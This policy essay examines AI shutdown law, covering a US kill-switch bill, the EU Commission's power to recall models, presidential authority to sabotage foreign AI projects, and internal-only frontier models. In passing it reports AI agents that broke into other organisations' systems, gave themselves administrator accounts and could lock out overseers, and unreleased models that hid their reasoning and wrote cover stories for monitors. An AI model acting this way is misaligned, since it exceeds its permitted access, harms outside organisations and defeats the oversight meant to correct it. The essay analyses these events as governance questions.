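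Thierer warns that standards would lead companies to aim for the legal minimum and stop "competing on safety". By contrast, Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, argues in the sponsors' announcement that developers who can shut down their agents will release them faster and win customers from those who can't. If Beall is right, companies should be building good switches without a law. But OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September even though the company had every reason to want it to work, which suggests that customers and competition had not been enough. A legal minimum would at least give companies a reason to test their switches. Thierer's objection applies more to the accord than to the bill, because the companies will write the accord's standards together.

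The hardest objection to answer is that the switch may fail when someone needs it. The Washington Examiner article describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. OpenAI's agents had already done something milder in July, when they gave themselves administrator accounts. Thierer considers it "very unlikely" that officials could use the bill to stop an intrusion immediately, and the procedure supports his view because it gives a company 15 days to report, while the OpenAI attack was over in three days.

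The sponsors reply that no law now requires companies to have a working switch. The bill would create that duty, but it does not expressly require anyone to practise using the switch. CISA's published standards for shutting a model down would be voluntary, and the compulsory check comes only after an order. A yearly drill with an inspector present would deal with much of this at little cost. A drill would not help with models whose weights a company has published. Lieu told CNBC in August that the urgent problem was "advanced closed-weight models" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The developer of a closed-weight model controls the machines it runs on or can call the firm that does.

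### Who pulls the trigger, on what, and when

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (October 2026), Klaassen and Frazier ask lawmakers who want kill switches who activates them, what they shut off and when that is justified. They consider the answers "dangerously unclear".

The bill gives responsibility to one secretary, whom Congress can question and a company can sue. The accord spreads responsibility across executives, auditors and directors, each of whom could plausibly say after a disaster that the decision had belonged to someone else.

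What an order would shut off is less clear. A frontier model exists as a main version, several saved copies and other models trained from it, and other companies may offer it through their own cloud services. An order naming only "GPT-5.6" would leave the company to decide which copies and related models it covered, so the secretary would need technical advice before signing as well as afterwards.

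The bill's test for a shutdown is too narrow because it makes officials wait for an incident even when they have good evidence of a coming catastrophe. It is also too broad, because a single act of concealment that harmed nobody could be grounds for an order. One remedy would be to allow a short order, perhaps for a week, on strong evidence of imminent danger, and to require a covered incident or a judge's approval for anything longer. California officials' November plan already includes the short order. The accord has no threshold, so each board would have to set its own, preferably before an emergency.

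### Prospects in Congress

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Its cosponsors include Moran and two Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam and Chris Pappas, who joined on 19 October. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the members elected in November take their seats. Otherwise it will lapse in early January and he will have to reintroduce it. Under the bill, the secretary could apparently give emergency orders from the day it became law, but the duty to maintain a switch would not apply until rules were issued, which would be due 90 days later. The European Commission, by comparison, already has the power to recall models.

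Lieu will be in a stronger position next year because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November, and their party will control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) nevertheless describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while a Republican is president. Committee politics may also slow legislation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because they want to keep control of the subject.

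A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, would turn something like the accord into law. It has sponsors from both parties, including Trahan, and covers risk management, outside audits and incident reports. Congress could sensibly pass both bills, since audits would give the secretary better evidence for an order. Trump, who has described his approach as letting companies police themselves, could veto either one. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats hold 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so if every member votes, an override would need at least 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

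## The European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model

While Congress considers its kill-switch bill, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can already order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It has had this power since 2 August 2026 under the AI Act of 2024. The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. Companies that offer these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

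### From an alert to a recall

National authorities police most AI applications, but only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes this arrangement as hybrid. The Commission's AI Office investigates, tests models and talks to companies. The Act reserves orders and fines for "the Commission" without naming an official who signs them. Presumably the 27 commissioners would approve an order together, or authorise Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, to issue it.

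A case can begin with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level (Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*). An alert needs at least 31 votes, half the panel plus one. Whistleblowers and companies that build products on the model can also give warnings.

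| Step | Who acts | Does a recall require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Scientific panel | No |
| Request for information | Commission | No |
| Evaluation, with access to the model | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board of member states | No, on the wording |
| Structured dialogue | AI Office and the company | No |
| Binding commitments | The company offers them and the Commission accepts | No |
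| Chance for the company to reply | Commission | Yes, but in an emergency it can come afterwards |
| Order to restrict, withdraw or recall | Commission | |

The evaluation is the most powerful of the early steps. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets officials or independent experts demand the same access as the company's own employees, including to the weights. They can also make the company switch off logs that would show what they are testing. Outside evaluators have struggled to get developers to agree to this much voluntarily.

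Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", and it can fine a company that does not comply. The Commission does not have to evaluate the model first. It does need an earlier evaluation to use a separate power, which lets it demand measures that reduce a systemic risk. It would be odd if the milder measure needed more evidence than the harshest one, and a company would surely say so in court. EU judges would also ask why a milder measure was not enough. A recall without an evaluation therefore looks lawful but would be easier to overturn.

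The company's procedural rights come from a 2019 regulation on unsafe products, which the AI Act applies to model providers (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*). The Commission must give its reasons and normally allow the company at least ten working days to reply before it acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, the Commission may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

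A company normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court in Luxembourg to annul an order. Suing does not suspend the order, so the company would have to ask the court's president for a suspension and show that it would otherwise suffer serious harm before the judgment. An appeal on points of law can follow. The EU courts can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### The first four months

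The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, just before these powers took effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed many of the rules on high-risk applications but left the enforcement sequence for general-purpose models unchanged. It also gave the AI Office new powers over applications that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The office can inspect premises and impose daily penalties in those cases. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that models on the market before August 2025 are exempt from full enforcement until August 2027. The models at the centre of the 2026 disputes are all newer.

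The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set dealt with safety, security and outside evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

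In October Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that she had called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October and that the office had asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. These may be the first set of August requests, which covered closely matching subjects. The inquiry was still gathering evidence in mid-October, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*. There is no public record of the Commission restricting or recalling a model by 5 December.

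In late July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, complained that Europe had met the Hugging Face attack with "silence" (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A day later, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

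The Commission's record with other technology laws also suggests a slow start. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. It also had more staff to enforce that law than it had for the AI Act. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement of the AI Act began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

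### A flaw found on a Thursday

Suppose that two days after a company releases a model in Europe, a customer discovers a jailbreak that seems to unlock dangerous hacking abilities and sends the prompts to the AI Office. How soon could the Commission lawfully order the model off the market?

The timetable below assumes that the model carries systemic risk, that the company runs it on its own servers, and that officials can test it through an ordinary account. It also assumes that the officials work through the weekend and that the commissioners agree quickly. The ten working days come from the 2019 regulation. The other durations are estimates, since the law sets no minimum for them.

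| | Urgent order | Order after a hearing | Every step in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert from the panel | Skipped | Skipped | 1 week |
| Information from the company | Phone call on Thursday | Phone call on Thursday | 2 weeks |
| Testing | Thursday and Friday | Thursday and Friday | 6 weeks |
| Structured dialogue | Skipped | Skipped | 2 weeks |
| Company's reply | After the order | 10 working days | 10 working days |
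| Drafting and approval | Saturday to Monday | Notice sent on Monday, order ready when the reply period ends | 1 week |
| Earliest order | Monday, 6 days after release | Tuesday, 3 weeks after release | About 14 weeks after the warning |

The Commission would take six days, compared with three for the American order that took Fable 5 offline. The difference comes from the weekend and the need for several people's approval, since nothing in the Act would stop a well-prepared Commission from acting on Thursday night. But the Commission calls informal talks with companies its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, so it would probably start by asking the company to withdraw the model. If the company agreed, the model could be offline that evening without any order.

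The Commission has two possible legal grounds for an urgent order, and each has a weakness. It could use the recall power directly and postpone the hearing, or it could use the implementing regulation, which has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. That regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage. But the Commission must first make a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning the company appears on first examination to have broken the AI Act.

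A model can have a flaw without the company having infringed the Act. A company that had tested its safeguards as heavily as Anthropic tested Fable's could plausibly say it had done what the Act required. Interim measures therefore suit a careless company better than a careful one whose model proved dangerous anyway. The recall power does not require an infringement, so it would be the better choice against the careful company.

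Companies also dispute whether the interim power is valid. CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology firms, objected to the draft in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), arguing that an implementing regulation cannot add to the powers in the Act. The Commission kept the interim measures but gave companies at least 21 days, rather than 14, to answer its findings before a fine. It could answer the objection by saying that the Act already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only sets out how to do so quickly. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the requirement of an infringement harder to explain. No court has ruled on whether the power is valid.

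### Models inside companies and outside Europe

The Commission's powers apply to any model offered in the EU, wherever it was trained. A developer based elsewhere must normally appoint a representative in the EU, to whom the Commission can send its demands. But a recall covers only the European market, so it would not stop Americans from using the model or stop a training run in California. A recall would be easier to obey than the American order against foreigners, because a company can block most users by location.

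The Commission's power over a model that only the developer's staff use is less clear. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as being on the market if the company builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. The exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk, which seems to bring internal deployment of those models within the Act. However, the passage comes from a recital, which guides interpretation without creating duties, and the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU. The Act probably would not cover a model that engineers used only in San Francisco, though the Commission would have a better case if colleagues in Dublin also used it.

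The Act also exempts research and testing before release, which is the obstacle in the OpenAI inquiry. Punto Informatico reported that a Commission official told reporters the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this as an open legal question. The official's reading makes sense as policy, since an escaped model is no longer in a controlled test, but it fits the Act's wording less well, because the Commission can hardly withdraw from the market a model that nobody was selling. The Commission has a stronger case with GPT-5.6, which also took part in the attack, because OpenAI had just released it to the public.

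Companies must tell the Commission when they know they are developing a model with systemic risk, so the Commission should often learn of a model before gaining the power to recall it.

### If the company refuses

The Commission cannot itself shut down servers in the United States, but it can fine a company that ignores a recall up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Before fining the company, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission therefore could not impose the fine until weeks after the company defied the order at best, and probably months.

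For a company with sales of €50 billion, a fifth of them in Europe, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, or about 55 days of European revenue. A company that expected to win in court might risk the fine. The list of finable conduct also covers defying measures under the recall power but does not mention interim measures, so a company could dispute whether defying an interim order was itself an offence. Most companies would still obey, because defying a safety order would alarm their customers and expose them to lawsuits if the model did harm.

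The AI Office can apply more pressure through its new power over applications. If it can lawfully order a company to correct an application such as ChatGPT, it can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company refuses. For the same company, that is nearly €7 million a day. But this power covers the application, not the model underneath, and the office must first notify the national authority in each market where it wants to restrict or recall the application.

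A refusal could also become a diplomatic dispute, since an American company that defied a recall could hope for Trump's support. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

### What the delay buys

Allowing time for a hearing protects against the kind of mistake that American officials seem to have made in June. Ten working days would have let Anthropic compare Fable with other companies' models before the order instead of after it. The Commission would have had to give its reasons in writing, and its independent experts would have had to declare their interests. CCIA Europe points out that an order against one model can disable many products, and the delay would have given companies that build on the model time to prepare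 a replacement.

These steps also make favouritism harder to hide. The Commission regulates both Mistral, a French developer, and its American competitors, and it has to weigh Trump's threats against calls in Europe for tougher enforcement. When the Commission issues a written decision rather than an informal request, a judge can ask why it treated two similar models differently.

The same delay could be disastrous in a real emergency. Suppose a flaw is real and there is a 5% chance each day that someone uses it to cause serious harm. The chance of harm before the order is then about 19% on the urgent timetable, 62% if the Commission waits for a hearing and 99% if it takes every step in turn. Even the urgent order, or an emergency order under the American bill, would have come too late to stop the three-day attack on Hugging Face.

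Hearing the company after an urgent order is a sensible compromise if the hearing comes quickly. The implementing regulation sets no end date for an interim measure, and the 2019 regulation uses "promptly" without a specific deadline. The Commission could commit to letting every urgent order lapse after three weeks unless it had heard the company and confirmed the order. A company that was in the right would then lose at most three weeks of European sales, which is as long as the route with a prior hearing takes.

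## Sabotage of a foreign AI project: how a president would authorise it

The European Commission can take a model off the EU market, but neither it nor any American regulator can stop a laboratory in another country from training the next one. A government that found a foreign project intolerable could negotiate, cut off the supply of chips, or secretly damage the project. In the United States, the president or, in some cases, the defense secretary would decide whether to damage it. No government has publicly admitted to sabotaging a frontier AI project, but a serious proposal would make the threat of sabotage a normal part of relations between great powers.

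### The proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made that proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that alone had it might dominate every other country, and a country that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage a project to build it before the project succeeds. If each side knows this, neither should dare to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

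The possible measures under MAIM form a ladder, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) summarises as rising from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks to wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence altogether.) Starting with a milder measure gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether that measure is enough.

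Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the proposal mixes a forecast with a recommendation. A commenter defending the proposal conceded that this "could have been clearer". The difference matters to a president because the forecast is that China might attack American data centres, while the recommendation is that he prepare attacks of his own and leave American projects somewhat exposed so that China feels safe.

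### What the law requires

American law offers three routes, and they differ in who must approve the operation and who hears about it.

The first is covert action, an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. § 3093) requires the president to determine in a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name every agency that will take a significant part. If there is no time to write one, someone must record the decision in writing as the president makes it and turn the record into a finding within 48 hours. A finding can't approve an operation after the fact or permit anything that violates the Constitution or a federal statute.

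The president must normally report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances he can limit the report to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each committee. He must then make sure the other committee members know that a finding exists and get a general description of it. After 180 days he has to show them the finding or give the eight his reasons for continuing to withhold it. He can also start the operation without advance notice, as long as he explains the delay and informs the committees "in a timely fashion", which the law doesn't define.

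The committees have no veto, because another section of the U.S. Code provides that these rules don't require their approval before an operation starts. Members can object in private or try to cut off funding later, but they can't lawfully take a classified objection to the press.

A president can sign a finding and still keep Congress uninformed. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan signed one that authorised the secret transfer of missiles to Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). Several months later his CIA director signed an agreement promising the Senate committee advance notice of significant arms supplies. Congress learned about the Iranian missiles only after a Lebanese magazine exposed the transfer that November. It tightened the law in 1991 but still allowed presidents to notify it late.

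The second route is a military cyber operation. Congress decided in 2018 that a secret military operation in cyberspace counts as a "traditional military activity", which the covert-action law exempts, so it needs no finding. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* (section 394 of title 10) lets the president or the defense secretary authorise one. The section is about defending the United States and its allies, so an attack on a foreign training run that had harmed nobody would not fit it easily. But it also covers operations under a military plan "as directed by the President or the Secretary", and government lawyers could probably interpret that wording very broadly.

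Approval can come from even lower down. A classified 2018 directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, let the Defense Department and its Cyber Command start cyber operations without White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. Joe Biden's administration reviewed the directive, and Donald Trump's second administration planned to re-examine it too, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*. Outsiders can't tell which operations now need the president's approval. An attack on a leading Chinese laboratory very likely would, given the risk of retaliation, but the requirement would come from executive policy, not statute.

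The third route is an open strike with missiles or bombs. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days (90 at most) unless Congress approves. Presidents of both parties have claimed that they can order limited strikes without Congress. In June 2025 Trump ordered the bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites without a vote in Congress. A strike on a data centre in China would be much harder to describe as limited, because China has nuclear weapons and the United States could not control how it responded.

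| | Covert action | Military cyber operation | Open strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The president, in a finding | The president, the defense secretary or a delegate | The president |
| Who in Congress hears | Intelligence committees, or eight leaders | Armed services and appropriations committees | Both chambers |
| When | Normally before it starts | Within 48 hours afterwards if "sensitive", otherwise in a quarterly briefing | Within 48 hours afterwards |
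| Can Congress veto it? | No | No | Disputed, and in practice not in time |

### What the choice of route changes

The same act of sabotage could use either of the first two routes. A few members of Congress would probably know beforehand if the CIA carried it out, while different members would find out afterwards if Cyber Command did. A president who expected the intelligence committees to object would therefore have a reason to prefer the military. Under section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the 48-hour notice applies to operations against a country the United States is not openly fighting, where officials expect at least a medium risk of side effects, detection or political retaliation, or where the secretary chooses to report.

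To classify a military operation as sensitive, planners have to write down estimates of its side effects and the chance of retaliation, a safeguard that a finding does not guarantee. But the planners work for the official who wants the operation, and no one outside the department has to read the estimates before it goes ahead.

Breaking into a foreign network takes time, so operators would want access long before anyone decided to do damage. Section 394 expressly includes "preparation of the environment" among the military's activities. Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that the notice rule leaves oversight of some of this groundwork unchanged. By the time a president considered sabotage, the intrusion might be years old, and the remaining step might look small. If the target found the intruders, it could not tell whether they were there for spying or sabotage.

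TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a scenario in which Beijing has overtaken American laboratories and is on the verge of AI that can improve itself. The president would decide whether to sabotage the Chinese project in a meeting with a few cabinet members, the intelligence chiefs and their lawyers. No one from the project could respond to the evidence, whereas Anthropic could at least try to do so in June. No court would review the decision in time, and probably none would review it at all, since American judges usually leave such questions to the elected branches. The only outsiders who might object beforehand are the members of Congress whom the president chose, or was required, to tell.

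### Stuxnet

The closest precedent is the operation against Iran's uranium centrifuges at Natanz. Software later known as Stuxnet made the centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as a model of sabotage. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted responsibility. Most of what is known about the approval comes from David Sanger's June 2012 account in the New York Times, which drew on interviews with current and former officials.

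According to Sanger, George W. Bush began the programme in 2006 under the name Olympic Games. Days before leaving office he urged Barack Obama to continue it, and Obama did. A small circle of officials knew about it. Obama followed the operation closely and approved its successive steps.

In the summer of 2010, a programming error let the software escape from Natanz and spread to computers around the world. A security firm in Belarus found it in June, and over the following months researchers elsewhere worked out what it was built to do. Sanger reported that Obama asked his advisers whether to shut the operation down. They told him it was unclear how much the Iranians knew, so he decided to continue, and within weeks a later version disabled about a thousand centrifuges.

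The operation had stayed secret for about four years, and the presidents' role in it for about six. Federal prosecutors then investigated the leak. James Cartwright, a retired general and former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to investigators about his contacts with reporters, and Obama pardoned him. The public learned who had authorised the operation because officials talked, not through any of the reporting rules. The government has never published whatever finding or order the two presidents signed.

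It is also unclear how much the operation achieved. Officials told Sanger that it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, while some outside experts doubted that it had done much. MIRI puts the damage at about 11% of the centrifuges that Stuxnet could have affected. If sabotage disabled 11% of an AI developer's computers at the start of a 100-day training run, and the rest kept working at the same speed, the run would finish about 12 days late. A president might reasonably decide that such a delay is not worth the risk of war.

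### Why a nuclear launch is a poor model

The best-known example of a drastic decision left to one person is an American president's power to order the use of nuclear weapons. The president identifies himself to the Pentagon with a code, and neither the defense secretary nor Congress has to agree. Officers are supposed to refuse an unlawful order, but they would have only minutes to recognise one. The two-person rule applies to the crews who handle and launch the weapons, so it stops a rogue officer from firing a missile but doesn't stop a president who is mistaken.

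This arrangement exists because a missile can cross from Russia to the United States in about half an hour, which may leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported attacks many times. In November 1979, a training exercise got into the live American warning system and appeared as a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused false reports of changing numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

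Those officers had a second source of evidence that did not share the fault of the first, and they had a simple question to answer, which was whether missiles were in the air. Experts with full access to an AI model still disagree about how dangerous it is, and a foreign intelligence service would know much less than the developer does. Even OpenAI took nine days to notice that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. A false alarm about a foreign project could last for months and grow, because there would be no equivalent of a clear radar screen to end the suspicion.

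Most projections, however, put the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years, according to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). If they are right, a president would rarely need the 48-hour allowance for an unwritten finding, let alone the right to skip notice to Congress. He would have time to ask a second agency to examine the evidence from scratch and to hear the eight leaders' objections. The need for speed that justifies sole authority over nuclear weapons is therefore a weak argument for sole authority over sabotage. It would be a stronger argument if automated research got out of control within days or weeks, as MIRI fears.

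### Would the threat keep anyone safe?

Critics of MAIM mostly accept that states might be tempted to attack. They doubt that the temptation can be turned into a stable balance.

Deterrence requires some idea of what is forbidden. A nuclear strike is easy to recognise, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step China should object. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. They add that a threat can work without a precise limit. The United States has hinted at nuclear retaliation for a devastating cyberattack on its infrastructure, and nobody has tested how severe the attack would have to be.

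This reply works better for attacks than for research. A country can easily avoid blacking out another's power grid, but AI already does a growing share of the work at leading laboratories, and it will be hard to say exactly when human work stops mattering. Analysts in Beijing could read METR's November report on faster progress at Anthropic and conclude that an American recursion was close. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks there may never be a decisive moment, because progress will be gradual and uneven across fields. In that case states would have less reason to attack, but any limit they chose would be more arbitrary.

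Seeing what a rival is doing is just as hard. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can spot a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed much less computing power than they expected. Officials could also make the opposite mistake and think China was racing ahead when it was stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service.

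Suppose, for illustration, that one suspicious project in 20 is about to give its owner overwhelming power, and that an intelligence agency flags 80% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the harmless ones. About 70% of the projects it flags are then harmless. If a president acts only when a second, independent agency with the same error rates also flags the project, that share falls to about 23%, but the president then misses 36% of the dangerous projects instead of 20%. The unilateralist's curse also applies between states, because any of several governments could act on its own mistaken estimate.

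Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections. They are right about the first point. MIRI finds the second argument circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed to get them by making that threat. The state might have to threaten something other than the AI project, which would start to resemble ordinary blackmail.

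The critics worry most about escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be believable. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", ready to strike on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the attempt at dominance is the aggressive act, and that an escalation ladder known in advance lets both sides stop early. A known ladder is probably safer than an improvised one. But its lowest rungs are covert, so the target may not realise it has been attacked, and a government that denies an attack can't also explain that it was meant as a warning.

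Sabotage may not be able to stop a project at all. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, move work to other data centres, or build underground. In the crisis exercises that MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both sides without halting either. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the largest projects have weak security and fragile supply chains, and need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too big and hot to hide easily. Protecting all this would take money and time away from research, so even a threat that never stopped a project could slow it.

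Hendrycks and colleagues make a good case that today's largest training runs are vulnerable to sabotage. Their case is weaker for training runs after the threat is announced, since a developer that expects an attack will spread its work across more sites. They want states to agree not to harden their projects too much. This would require each government to leave its most valuable technology vulnerable to its main rival, and to trust the rival's leader not to order an attack because of a bad briefing.

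The critics' alternatives try to rely less on that trust. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and invest in surviving whatever harm AI causes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attacker would gain little. But a promise not to attack is easy to break, and resilience would also protect a reckless project from being stopped. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at chip production or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That would make mistakes rarer, but governments would have to give up a good deal of useful AI.

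### A line to Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on one modest precaution at their Washington summit in September 2026. A White House fact sheet of 25 September announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text does not use the term.) The two governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). News reports soon called the channel a hotline. In the sentences announcing it, neither government defined an incident or said which office would answer.

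The channel would be most useful after an accident. If agents like OpenAI's broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese hospital, American officials could quickly say that nobody had ordered the attack and share what they knew about stopping it. China would then have less reason to retaliate against what looked like a state attack.

A hotline would help less with a suspected bid for dominance. An American official could ask why a Chinese company had suddenly tripled its use of computing power, but the question might reveal what American spies could see, and the answer might be false. Still, asking is much less risky than sabotage, and a refusal to answer would also be some evidence. A president could make it a rule to call before signing a finding, unless the call would let the other side finish the project.

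Both sides also have to be willing to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The Pentagon said Beijing declined the call.

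## Decisions made in secret: internal models, scenarios and crisis exercises

No federal law requires an AI company to tell any member of Congress about a dangerous model that it keeps for its own staff, whereas a president who approves covert sabotage abroad must normally tell at least eight members. In November 2026, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about whether to keep their strongest models in-house permanently or to stop training new ones.

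### The debate over internal-only models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

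Some insiders think researchers can fix this, some would limit future frontier models to internal deployment, and some want training to stop. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise in which outsiders would get products for business, science and mathematics but not the full abilities of the model behind them.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also pointed out that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. Neither spokesperson said who would make such a decision.

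All the employees were anonymous, and people who want their company to stop are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than people who are content. The article is therefore better evidence that the debate exists than of how many people are on each side. The claim about the models' power is easier to believe because the public has seen some of what they can do. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

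Anthropic had withheld a strong model from release before. In August it disclosed "Model 2", an unreleased model that was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks. Staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to sell.

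Keeping a model internal prevents strangers from misusing it, but does little to stop the model from misbehaving on its own. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had never been released. An internal model can also keep speeding up its developer's research, so the company gives up some sales but keeps much of its advantage over competitors. Executives under commercial pressure will find it easier to keep a model internal than to end training, even if the employees who want to stop are right about the danger.

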